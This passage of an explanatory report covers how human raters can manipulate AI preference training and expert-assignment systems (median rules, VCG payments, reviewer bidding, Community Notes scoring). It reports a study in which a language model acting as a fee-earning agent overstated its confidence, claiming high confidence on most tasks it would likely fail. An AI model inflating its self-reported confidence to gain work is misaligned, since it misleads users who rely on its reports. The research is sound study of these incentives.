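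A rule that protects whoever would be worst off has the same weakness. The paper shows that a rater can gain under such a rule by pretending the fairer answer would hurt them.

### The price of ruling out every lie

Without further assumptions, a strategyproof method can perform very badly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that with k raters, any such method has a worst-case loss of at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where the best model has an average value of about 1. This bound is 0.8 with five raters and 0.99 with a hundred, and more data doesn't reduce it.

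The proof treats training as a vote among several possible answers to one prompt. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A training method that picks an answer from these preferences is in effect a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s shows that if three or more answers can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater's favourite always wins.

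Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worthless to the other four raters, who all prefer the dictator's second choice. The favourite has a total value of about 1 and the second choice about 5, so the method loses about 80% of the value it could have achieved. A rule that allows only two answers to win avoids dictatorship, but it can't choose a third answer even when every rater prefers it.

Picking the dictator at random doesn't help either. If five raters have five different favourites but share a second choice, a random dictator never picks the shared answer, and the method again loses 80%. The published proof for randomized methods seems to have a gap, because it assumes that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed answers. Tossing a coin between one rater's top two answers is also strategyproof, and it picks the shared answer half the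 time. This rule also loses 80% if every rater ranks the shared answer third instead of second, but the proof doesn't include that case.

The theorem describes the worst-case set of preferences and doesn't estimate how often it occurs. If raters mostly agree, even a dictatorship loses little. The theorem also doesn't show that manipulable methods do better. It compares strategyproof methods with the best model for the raters' true preferences, which no method can reliably find if raters lie. In the example with eleven raters, the manipulated method achieves about 1% of the possible value, while a random dictator would choose the accurate answer ten times out of eleven.

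### A median of learned preferences

The same paper proposes a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It gives up exact strategyproofness and limits what the model can be asked to trade off. The method has five steps:

1. For each rater, find the feature weights that make their recorded choices most probable.
2. Draw a region around this estimate that probably contains the weights behind the rater's choices. The region shrinks as the rater compares more pairs.
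3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible model by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

The last two steps are the pessimistic part. They prevent the method from choosing a model whose apparent advantage rests on thin data.

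The guarantee assumes that the average feature values a model can achieve form a hyperrectangle, meaning the company can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best model then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Raters are effectively voting on whether to maximize or minimize each feature separately, so exaggerating a preference has no effect.

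When features conflict, exaggeration can pay again. Suppose a model can be either detailed or brief, and three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The medians favour brevity until the first rater, who prefers detail, claims a weight of 5 for it. This raises the median weight for detail to 5 and makes the model detailed. If the model could be both detailed and brief, both medians would be positive with or without the lie, and the lie would change nothing. The box assumption is demanding because it rules out such conflicts, which are common in real answers. It also explains how the method avoids the impossibility theorem, since the theorem's proof requires the model to choose one answer from several, which forces a trade-off.

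A small incentive to lie remains even with the box, because the company has to estimate the weights. Suppose a rater slightly likes a feature and honestly picks the answer with more of it 55% of the time. In 25 comparisons, there is about a 31% chance that most of the rater's choices favor the answer with less of the feature. The rater can avoid this by always picking the answer with more of it. With 1,000 comparisons the risk is below 0.1%, so lying gains the rater little.

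With probability at least 1 − δ, the method limits the gain from misreporting to

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons per rater and C a constant. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. The factor κ measures how well a rater's comparisons cover all the models that the company might end up with. Ordinary performance guarantees need good coverage only of the best model, but a liar can push training towards a very different one. Raters can't change κ themselves, because it depends on which pairs they see.

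A second bound limits how far the chosen model falls short of the best one:

C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best model only. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term steady, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, and the real need may be smaller.

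The first term is too optimistic for lopsided preferences. It relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as the number of raters grows, which is true when preferences are symmetrical around the average but not in general. Suppose 70% of raters mildly enjoy jokes in medical answers, with a weight of 1, and 30% hate them, with a weight of −5. The average weight is −0.8, so the best model avoids jokes, but the median is 1, so the method adds as many jokes as it can. Recruiting more raters doesn't change this.

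The paper's main text supports the method with proofs and reports no experiments.

### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids dictatorship by treating the model's work as a long series of choices between two answers. The company uses each rater's preferences to work out which answer they would choose, then settles each choice by a vote. Any voting rule works, including majority voting, if an extra vote never hurts an answer and a unanimous vote always wins. Raters can't exaggerate a vote that has only two possible values, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to choices between two answers.

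The result assumes that raters' preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the company knows what questions the model will be asked. Under these assumptions, a single trained model can give every rater the same expected benefit as the votes would, either exactly or as closely as the company likes, although its answers to individual questions may differ.

One version draws a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. Raters can then do no better than to answer honestly, even if they don't know their chances of being drawn, as long as their answers don't affect those chances. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF can approach this rule. If raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those the model gets in use, the trained model gives each rater the same expected benefit as a vote on each question would.

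This result and the finding that existing methods reward lies describe different uses of the data, which explains the apparent contradiction. The manipulable methods estimate how strongly each rater feels and pick the model with the highest combined score. In the result about ordinary RLHF, the model chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that reflect the votes. A company that trains its model to produce the top-scoring answer out of many loses this protection against lies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF resembles a Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how many rivals voters rank below it, so voters can gain by ranking their favorite's strongest rival last.

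Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that following a random rater can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, as with the jokes. They used people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers to estimate the loss. The rule lost only a limited part of the benefit in these four datasets because the extreme pattern didn't occur.

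Some of the 2,387 people who had compared the AI answers were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This was also true under ordinary RLHF and under the model with the highest total benefit. The study assumed the recorded choices were honest, so it measured what is lost by protecting against strategic raters, not how people behave when they have a reason to lie.

### Two verdicts on the median

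In 2024, Hao and Duan called the median untruthful, which seems to contradict Moulin's result, but the two make different assumptions about what raters want. Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants the company to select their own report as the median. A rater whose ideal value is 8 then has a reason to report something close to 5, where the median is likely to fall. Everyone does the same, so the reports converge on a common value that may be nobody's real opinion. A rater who wants the median itself to be close to 8 has no such reason, because changing their report from 8 to 5 doesn't bring the median any closer.

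The 2026 paper by Hao and Duan is closer to the standard view. It accepts that the median resists lies by individuals and groups when each person has one ideal value. Its formal objection is that the median can perform badly even if everyone is honest, because it never learns to give the best rater more weight. If one rater is always right and the median is always at least 0.7 away from the truth, the squared error is about 0.5 or more in every round. The paper's conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods, but its lemma on the median doesn't show this.

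The 2024 result is still a useful warning about pay, because a company that takes the median of its raters' reports and then rewards those closest to it creates the kind of raters that Hao and Duan described.

### What reputation does to a median

A company can combine reputation with a median by giving each rater a weight. It sorts the reports from lowest to highest, adds up the weights in that order, and picks the report at which the running total passes half the combined weight. Suppose the rater with an ideal value of 8 has a weight of 3 and the other four have weights of 1. The combined weight is 7, and the running total passes 3.5 at the report of 6. The heavier weight moves the result from 5 to 6, but the rater can't move it further by reporting 10 instead of 8. If the weights are fixed in advance, the weighted median resists exaggeration just as the ordinary one does.

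The protection ends when one rater holds more than half the weight. In this example, any weight above 4 lets the last rater decide the result alone. Log-odds weights can easily produce such a rater because they rise steeply for near-perfect records. If the rater holds less than half, the damage is limited because the result stays between the honest raters' lowest and highest reports. The same threshold applies to the combined weight of a coordinated group or of several accounts under one owner, so capping each account's weight isn't enough.

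Weights that depend on past reports bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the company raises the weight of raters who agree with the final result. In an early round, the last rater could report 5 instead of 8. The median would be 5 either way, but the lie would earn the rater more weight in later rounds. If this eventually raises the rater's weight to 3 and the others stay at 1 because they sometimes dissent honestly, the median in a later round moves from 5 to 6. With a median, most raters can't change the result, so they lose nothing by hiding their views.

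Weighting raters by accuracy instead of agreement removes the reward for false agreement where a correct answer exists. But a rater can still earn a high weight with accurate ratings and then use it to steer the model, and questions about how cautious a model should be have no correct answer to check against. It is safer to set the weights before a project starts and keep them fixed until it ends. Raters who expect to work on the next project may still pretend to agree, unless the company ignores their reports from the current project when it sets the new weights.

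### Charging for influence

Payments can discourage lying when the rule for combining reports would otherwise make it worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) studies groups that each report a reward model to a company, which trains one language model for all of them. Without payments, a group that values answers differently can usually gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. For example, it can understate the value of one answer to make the model more likely to produce another that the group prefers. Only a group that values all answers equally never has a reason to lie.

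The usual remedy is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each rater for the loss that their participation causes the others. Suppose answer A is worth $50 to each of two raters, while B is worth $75 to the first and nothing to the second, so A has the higher total value. If the first rater lies to make the model give B, they gain $25 but must pay the $50 that the second rater loses, which leaves them $25 worse off.

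Honest raters can also owe money under this scheme. Without the second rater, the company would choose B, so the second rater's presence costs the first $25. The second rater therefore owes $25, even though they answered truthfully. An employer could deduct such charges from a fixed wage, but raters would probably object. The scheme seems better suited to organizations that want a say in a shared model than to people hired to judge its answers.

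*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses VCG payments alongside peer prediction, but the two address different motives. Peer prediction pays raters for informative reports, while VCG charges them for changing the outcome. That charge doesn't stop someone willing to pay it. If a drug maker values a favourable answer at $1 million and patients' total losses are smaller, the drug maker can report its preference honestly and win.

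Raters can defeat VCG payments more cheaply by colluding. Suppose several raters value A at $30 in total, and two colluders each value B at $5. If each colluder claims that B is worth $100, B wins. Neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough for B to win.

Hao and Duan point out that most payment schemes for AI preference data handle a single round or a fixed dataset. These schemes don't cover a rater who works over many rounds and accepts a loss now to gain influence later. Settling a payment for every question is also expensive.

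### Training that tolerates false labels

A company can also try to train a good model despite some false labels, without trying to change raters' motives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three such methods from 2024. Mandal and colleagues assume an adversary can change both the labels and the recorded features of the answers in a fixed share of the data. The other two methods, by Bukharin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, consider only reversed preferences.

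Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and a tenth of the labels come from people who always choose B. A's share falls to 63%, and the estimated difference between the reward scores of A and B falls from 0.85 to 0.53. The reward model still ranks A first, but it ranks B first once more than about 29% of the labels come from these people. A robust method then needs other information to recover the right order, such as patterns across other questions or a record of who supplied each label.

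A tolerance for false labels across the whole dataset can hide a much higher share of them on one topic. If 1% of all labels are false and they all concern a topic that makes up 3% of the data, a third of the labels on that topic are false. A's share of that topic's labels drops to 47%, and the model learns the wrong preference. Its average performance barely changes, because the other 97% of the data is clean.

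Robust training also sets its tolerance as a share of labels rather than raters, so one rater who supplies a fifth of the data can use up a 20% tolerance alone. An unweighted median gives that rater the same weight as any other. But the median needs enough comparisons from every rater to estimate their preferences, which is hard when each person sees only a few tasks.

Neither reputation scores nor expertise matching removes the reward for a successful lie about a narrow topic. Such a lie is easiest when only a few raters judge that topic.

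## Matching tasks to raters' expertise

Expertise matching gives each topic to a small group of raters because they judge it better than others would. Expertise is a rater's competence on a task's subject, whereas a reputation score summarizes their past conduct on whatever tasks they were given. A rater with a spotless record on cough medicine may know nothing about heart drugs, and a cardiologist may have a poor record because they rushed through dull questions about something else.

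Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, built this distinction into the Bradley–Terry formula for raters' preferences by adding a factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))),

where r now stands for an answer's true value, and β measures the rater's expertise and can differ for every pair of answers. If A is better by two points, a rater with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 picks it 55% of the time. The same person can have the higher value on heart drugs and the lower one on skin creams. A low β stands for random mistakes. The formula has no term for an expert who recognizes the better answer and reports the other one.

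One study measured how much expertise matters in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four programs with different specialities acted as raters, comparing short clips of behaviour. The walking figure scored 259 on average when the training algorithm picked a program at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the most expert one. The pole-balancing score rose from 396 to 756, but it varied so much between the five runs that this gain is less certain. Avoiding comparisons that fell outside every program's speciality added little.

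The algorithm in this experiment was given each program's true β, which no company knows for its raters. REALM's single score per rater can't replace β, because it doesn't show which subjects a rater is good at. A company that wants to match by subject therefore needs other signals.

### What companies can use as evidence of expertise

Self-declared skills are very easy to collect, but raters can make them up with almost no effort. A qualifying test measures competence directly, but the company has to write one for each subject, and raters can share the answers. Publications are harder to fake, though few people outside research have any. A rater's past accuracy on the topic is the most relevant evidence, but it is usually the scarcest.

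Raters can also say which tasks they would like. At scientific conferences, where this is called bidding, peer reviewers look through the submitted papers and mark the ones they are eager or willing to review. Bids are informative because interested reviewers tend to write better reviews, but reviewers can bid however they like.

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can manipulate almost anything used to assign reviewers, including their declared expertise and the list of publications they supply. In extreme cases, authors have invented reviewers to get the assignment they wanted.

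### From match scores to an assignment

The company combines its signals into a match score s(r, t) for every rater r and task t. It then looks for the assignment with the highest total,

sum of s(r, t) × a(r, t) over all raters and tasks,

where a(r, t) is 1 if rater r gets task t and 0 otherwise. Every task must get a fixed number of raters, and no rater may get more than a maximum number of tasks. These load limits matter because the best-matched people would otherwise receive far more work than they could do. Standard algorithms solve the problem quickly even for thousands of raters, and large AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML have assigned papers this way.

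Suppose three raters each take one task:

| Rater | Heart | Skin | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The best assignment gives Ana the heart task, Ben the skin task and Carla the drug task, for a total of 2.2. Suppose a drug maker pays Ben to judge the drug task. If he inflates his score for it from 0.2 to 0.9, the best assignment appears to be Ana on heart, Ben on drugs and Carla on skin, with a total of 2.3. Ben gets the task he wanted, and the true total falls to 1.6.

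Ben has to claim more than 0.8 for this to work, which might look suspicious in someone with no background in drugs. He can draw less attention by also hiding what he is good at. If he reports 0 for skin, any claim above his true 0.2 for drugs is enough, because his reported scores no longer make skin the better assignment for him. A company that looks only for exaggerated claims would miss this.

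### How bids capture papers

Peer review is the best-studied case of this kind of manipulation. Some reviewers want to get a friend's paper accepted, perhaps in return for a favourable review of their own work at another conference. Others want to reject a paper that competes with theirs or challenges their views. Jecmen and colleagues call this torpedo reviewing and quote a warning that two or three hostile people among hundreds could block a new line of research by bidding for every paper on it.

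They also quote a report that investigators in one computer science community found a collusion ring, a group of committee members and authors who bid for one another's papers and pushed to get them accepted. Such reports are anecdotal and don't show how common the practice is.

*Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) measures how well dishonest bids work. Conferences don't publish their real bids, so the researchers built an artificial conference from 2,446 published AI papers and 2,483 of their authors, and generated bids that imitated the statistics of a real conference. Each paper needed three reviewers, and nobody reviewed more than six papers. The researchers calculated match scores with a formula that NeurIPS used in 2014, which combines subject area, text similarity and bids.

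The dishonest reviewer used Ben's trick of bidding "eager" on one target paper and leaving every other bid blank. Across 400 target papers, the trick raised the chance of getting the paper from zero to more than 70% for reviewers who honestly ranked between 16th and 31st for it. Even those ranked below 2,000th got it 40% of the time. This makes corruption easier to arrange, because an author who wants a friendly reviewer can approach almost anyone at the conference instead of only the few real experts.

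### Predicting bids instead of obeying them

Wu and colleagues proposed using bids only as training data. Their system learns from everyone's bids which kinds of reviewer want which kinds of paper, then uses a reviewer's predicted interest in a paper as the match score. A reviewer who bids on a single paper gives the system less evidence of what suits them, and in the experiment this lowered their chance of being assigned that paper.

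Colluders who know how the system works can still manipulate it by coordinating their bids. A reviewer ranked 51st for a paper was assigned it up to 5% of the time when bidding alone and 22% when colluding in a group of ten, so the researchers added a second check. For each of a paper's top fifty candidates, it recalculates the score without the candidate's own bids and without those of the few reviewers who raised the score most. Candidates who then drop out of the top fifty can't review the paper.

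When the check allowed for groups of up to five, it caught nearly all successful attacks by groups of that size. It also excluded 66% of the honest candidates in the top fifty and 14% of those in the top five. Most of the excluded candidates would not have got the paper anyway, so the average text similarity between papers and reviewers did not fall. But 24 papers had too few reviewers, and organizers would have had to fill those places by hand. Under the new system, 43% of assignments went to someone who had bid for the paper, compared with 99% under the 2014 formula, mostly because the new system predicts interest instead of following the bids.

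The experiment tested the defence against colluders who did not know about the second check. The defence does not address dishonest reviewers who are already among the fifty best matches, since they don't need to manipulate their bids. It also depends on nobody being able to manipulate the other evidence, such as text similarity.

### Matching by text

The last assumption is doubtful. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluding authors and reviewers can exploit the text-matching system to get a reviewer assigned to a target paper, even if the conference has no bidding. Authors control the text of the submission and reviewers have some control over the papers that represent them, so a colluding pair can influence both sides of the comparison.

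Conferences still depend on text matching because they receive too many papers to assign by hand, and researchers continue to improve it. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract keywords from each paper a reviewer has published in the last two years. It joins the keywords into one profile, keeping repetitions so that a term from ten papers counts for more than a term from one, and compares the profile with the submitted paper. This avoids an error of older systems, which could mistake a reviewer for an expert on graphs because they had once co-authored a paper about them.

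To test the system, the researchers emailed people who had recently published papers and asked them to rate their own expertise on specific papers from 1 to 5. They collected 1,055 usable ratings. When two ratings differed, such as those from two reviewers of the same paper, RATE ordered them correctly 77.4% of the time on average across this dataset and an older one. A 2013 method that mainly counts shared words reached 71.5%. Two large language models that scored each match directly reached about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

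In *MERIT* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists three to six kinds of expertise that a paper's reviewer would need and marks one or two as essential. For a paper that tests a new training algorithm on standard benchmarks, knowledge of optimization might be essential and knowledge of the benchmarks secondary. A small model learns to check a reviewer's publications against these lists, and its judgments are then used to train a faster system that can handle a whole conference. The faster system ordered 77.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.9% for RATE on the same test.

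The small model also classified reviewers as suitable or unsuitable, where suitable meant that they had rated their own expertise at 4 or 5. It was right 71.6% of the time, but about 38% of the reviewers it accepted had rated themselves lower. Even with honest data, then, the best current systems often choose people who don't consider themselves experts on the paper.

Neither system's published accuracy was measured under manipulation. Liu and colleagues mention manipulated reviewer selection as a possible misuse but did not test for it, and MERIT's main experiments measured only how well it matched expertise. The volunteers who supplied the ratings also had nothing to gain from them, whereas a reviewer who wanted a particular paper would have a reason to claim a 5. RATE's use of repeated keywords may also help reviewers manipulate their matches if they can choose which publications represent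 them, though nobody has shown that this works.

### Putting a cap on every match

Jecmen and colleagues limit the effect of manipulation without trying to detect it. They cap each reviewer's probability of being assigned any particular paper. With a cap of 50%, even a reviewer who fakes a perfect match misses the target paper at least half the time. The guarantee holds however the reviewer manipulates the scores and whatever their motive.

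An algorithm first finds the assignment probabilities with the highest expected total match, subject to the cap and the usual load limits. It then draws an assignment with these probabilities. Drawing each pair separately might give one paper five reviewers and another none, so the algorithm instead shifts probability around loops of linked papers and reviewers until every probability is 0 or 1. It chooses the direction of each shift at random, with odds that keep each pair's overall chance of being matched the same.

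In the example with three raters, a 50% cap leads to a coin toss between two assignments. One is the best assignment, with a total of 2.2. The other gives Ana the drug task, Ben the heart task and Carla the skin task, with a total of 1.1. If Ben inflates his score for the drug task to 0.9, his chance of getting it rises from 0 to 50%, whereas without the cap it rises to 100%. But the cap also lowers the expected total with honest scores to 1.65, or 75% of the best.

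The loss is large because, with only three raters, there are no good substitutes for the best match. A big conference has many people who could review each paper nearly as well as the best match. On data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference, a 50% cap preserved 90.8% of the highest possible total match score. Match scores are only a proxy for the quality of reviews, so this figure doesn't show how much worse the conference's decisions would become.

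A rating company can estimate the loss of accuracy more easily. In the medical example, matched panels got about 2 of the 200 answers wrong and random panels about 20. A 50% cap gives each five-person panel two or three specialists and fills the rest with non-specialists. If the company draws both groups evenly, these panels get about 10 answers wrong. The three colluding heart specialists, who decided all fifty heart answers under strict matching, now decide only about three outright. If they always vote for the wrong verdict, they also get that verdict on about 13 more heart answers, where two of them are on the panel and an honest member makes a mistake. The cap therefore removes most of their power and loses less than half as much accuracy as fully random panels do.

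The cap applies to each reviewer separately, so a group can get around it. If a paper needs three reviewers and nobody can have more than a 50% chance of being assigned to it, six colluders with the highest scores would fill all three places. One person with six accounts could do the same, so the conference still has to check identities.

Organizers can also avoid assigning reviewers who know each other to the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment is computationally intractable in general if organizers can set a separate limit for each pair of reviewers on each paper. It becomes manageable if they group reviewers, for example by university, and allow at most one from each group on a paper. On the ICLR data, assignments with this restriction preserved as much of the match as those without it. The restriction only works against connections that organizers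 know about, and a ring that formed in a private chat may span many universities.

### Dividing the work between people and an AI rater

A company can also consider an AI rater for each task and use people only where the AI is likely to be wrong. In their fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues did this by running their AI rater fifty times on each sentence and defining its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with human verdicts.

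This happened for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of those, and the human majority was right on 71.3%. That gap explains why the combined system beat the AI alone.

The researchers then tried showing people different parts of the AI rater's output. People who saw its verdict and reasoning were more accurate than unaided people where the AI was right, but less accurate where it was wrong. When people saw only search results and quotations from websites, individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right and didn't fall where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

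The benefit of the extra help didn't last. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The combined system, at 90.3%, was still more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate. A company that divides work this way has to keep measuring both its raters and its AI.

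Nobody in these experiments had a reason to misreport. Dividing the sentences between humans and the AI would limit how much strategic raters could distort the results, because human verdicts are used for only about 15% of the sentences. But it would also give those raters the sentences on which the AI is least able to check them. An AI rater that is right 60.5% of the time can't show that a human verdict is false, so the company would need other evidence, such as audits, for those sentences.

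### When confidence decides who gets the work

Confidence is a useful signal only if it is honest. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed a game in which an AI agent earns a fee for every task it gets. The agent learns its true chance of success on a task, then reports high or low confidence. The user either hires the agent or does the task herself, and she sees how well it performs only if she hires it. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or wants to maximize its fees. The game lasts two rounds, so a bad first impression can cost the agent the second fee.

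They proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever a failure followed a high-confidence report. The agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest. The agent's concern for the second fee can reduce exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

The researchers also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. The researchers calculated that users who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could gain from delegation. In a further test with real mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 points when the researchers asked for it directly and by about 19 points in the game.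 Its reports were also less useful in the game for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the average gap in confidence between them fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

These findings don't directly undermine the system that Jain and colleagues tested, because it calculates confidence from the agreement between repeated runs and the AI rater earns nothing for being chosen. They matter more for a company that asks people how confident they are and pays them for each task they receive. Those people have the same reason to exaggerate as the agent in the model, although the study did not test people.

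Unlike the user in the game, an employer can use a proper scoring rule to score raters' stated confidence against later audits. But Arghal and colleagues note that these rules' guarantees can fail when forecasters have a stake in the decision that depends on their forecast. A rater's stake is the payment for the task, so the penalty for exaggerating has to outweigh that payment.

### Why better matching makes experts harder to check

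The more narrowly a company defines the right expertise, the fewer people qualify, and the easier it is for a small group to control the verdict. If three raters collude and the company draws each panel of three at random from everyone it considers qualified, the colluders are more likely to land on the same panel when the pool is small.

| Qualified raters | Chance that a given colluder is on the panel | Chance that colluders hold a majority |
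|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 70% |
| 10 | 30% | 18% |
| 20 | 15% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 2% |

A drug maker who wants to influence a verdict knows whom to approach when only five raters are qualified. If the pool had thirty raters, a bribe to one of them would usually go to someone who never sees the task. But if only five people know the subject well, the pool can reach thirty only by adding 25 who know it less well.

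A small pool also makes audits harder. If a heart specialist reports that an answer is safe, a general auditor may not know enough to disagree, and another specialist may belong to the same group. Paying more doesn't solve this quickly. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that stronger incentives may attract more reviewers but can't create scarce expertise on demand.

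Under one proposal, an expert's judgment should not affect a decision until someone else has independently checked whether it is clear, well supported and correctly interpreted. Part of this check needs less expertise than the original judgment. A non-specialist may be unable to say whether two drugs interact dangerously, but can check whether the specialist cited a study and whether the study reports what the specialist claims.

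The fact-checking experiment gives this idea some support, since raters not selected for fact-checking skill did better when they saw quotations from sources. But the AI rater that chose those quotations had no incentive to mislead them. A dishonest specialist can cite only the studies that favour one side, and a rater has to know the field to notice which ones are missing.

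## Balancing rules and agreement across viewpoints

When only five people know a subject well, a company can't rely on them to check one another, but it can still control how much each person contributes and who must agree on a verdict. Balancing rules do this without estimating anyone's skill or honesty.

An equal-load rule gives every rater the same number of tasks. If twenty raters produce 1,000 verdicts and the fastest supplies 300, that person's habits and motives shape 30% of the data. Under equal load, each rater supplies 5%. This protects against one prolific rater, but a person with six accounts still gets six shares of the tasks, and the best raters can't do more than the worst.

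A quota reserves places for groups, such as age bands, countries or political parties. It protects against a group that dominates only because more of its members applied. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which small, politically balanced groups of raters predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. But a quota only determines who votes. If two equal groups then decide by majority, one can still win with a few votes from the other.

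Requiring agreement across viewpoints means that a verdict takes effect only if people who usually disagree both support it. A large, united faction therefore gains little by adding more of its own votes, but each side gets something close to a veto.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined quotas and cross-viewpoint agreement in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. It recruited about 1,000 Americans to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them through Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote and looks for statements that every group supports.

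The largest test of the third rule is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since late 2025, AI accounts have also written notes, which the same human raters evaluate. There were 27 such accounts in 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

### Quotas and false identities

Suppose a company wants fifty raters from each of two political groups. It gets 900 applicants from the first group and 100 from the second, and picks at random within each. An applicant from the first group has a 5.6% chance of getting a place, and one from the second has a 50% chance. Someone from the first group can therefore improve their chances about ninefold by claiming to belong to the second.

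The same lie helps colluders. If fifty colluders from the first group claim to belong to the second, they can expect to take about 17 of its fifty places. Without a quota, they could expect about five of the hundred places overall. The quota gives them about three times as many places, and their ratings are counted as those of the group it was meant to protect.

Whether a company can catch raters who lie about belonging to a group depends on the kind of group. Documents can prove age, residence or a medical licence, but not a political opinion. Asking for evidence of someone's religion or sexuality would be intrusive and in many places illegal. The company can compare an applicant's answers with answers they gave before they knew about the quota, which catches people who change their story but not people who lied from the start. It can also check whether a rater judges like the rest of their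 group, but that test penalizes members with unusual opinions, and a careful impostor can pass it by imitating the group.

Self-reports are more trustworthy when nothing depends on them. Wojcik and colleagues ended a survey of randomly chosen Twitter users with an optional question about their political party. These users gained nothing by lying, so their answers are a reasonable way to test whether a balancing rule works. Such answers would be a weaker basis for running the rule, because raters could then gain by lying.

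Community Notes doesn't ask raters about their politics. Meta has copied the system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta uses only contributors' past ratings to judge who usually disagrees with each other.

### How Community Notes infers a viewpoint

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then fits one equation to all the ratings at once:

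predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

Leniency is a rater's general tendency to approve notes. The two viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs from negative to positive. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and the equation predicts a higher rating. The scale comes from who agrees with whom, without anyone labeling it left or right, and in practice it usually matches political orientation.

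The system chooses values that keep the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, this penalty was five times as heavy for helpfulness and leniency as for viewpoints. The system therefore attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint, and only the rest can count toward the note's helpfulness.

Under the basic test described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

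The calculation for one note is like fitting a straight line to a graph with one point per rater. The horizontal axis shows the rater's viewpoint, and the vertical axis shows their rating minus the overall mean and their leniency. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the note's helpfulness.

### A worked example

Suppose the overall mean is 0.17, about its real value on X. Suppose also that half the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1, nobody is especially lenient or harsh, and there are no penalties.

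If everyone at +1 approves a note and everyone at −1 rejects it, the points lie at 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 and 0 − 0.17 = −0.17. The line between them has a height of 0.33 at the zero point, which is too low for X to publish the note. If both sides approve, the line is flat at 0.83.

| Support at +1 | Support at −1 | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
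| 100% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 0 | Yes |
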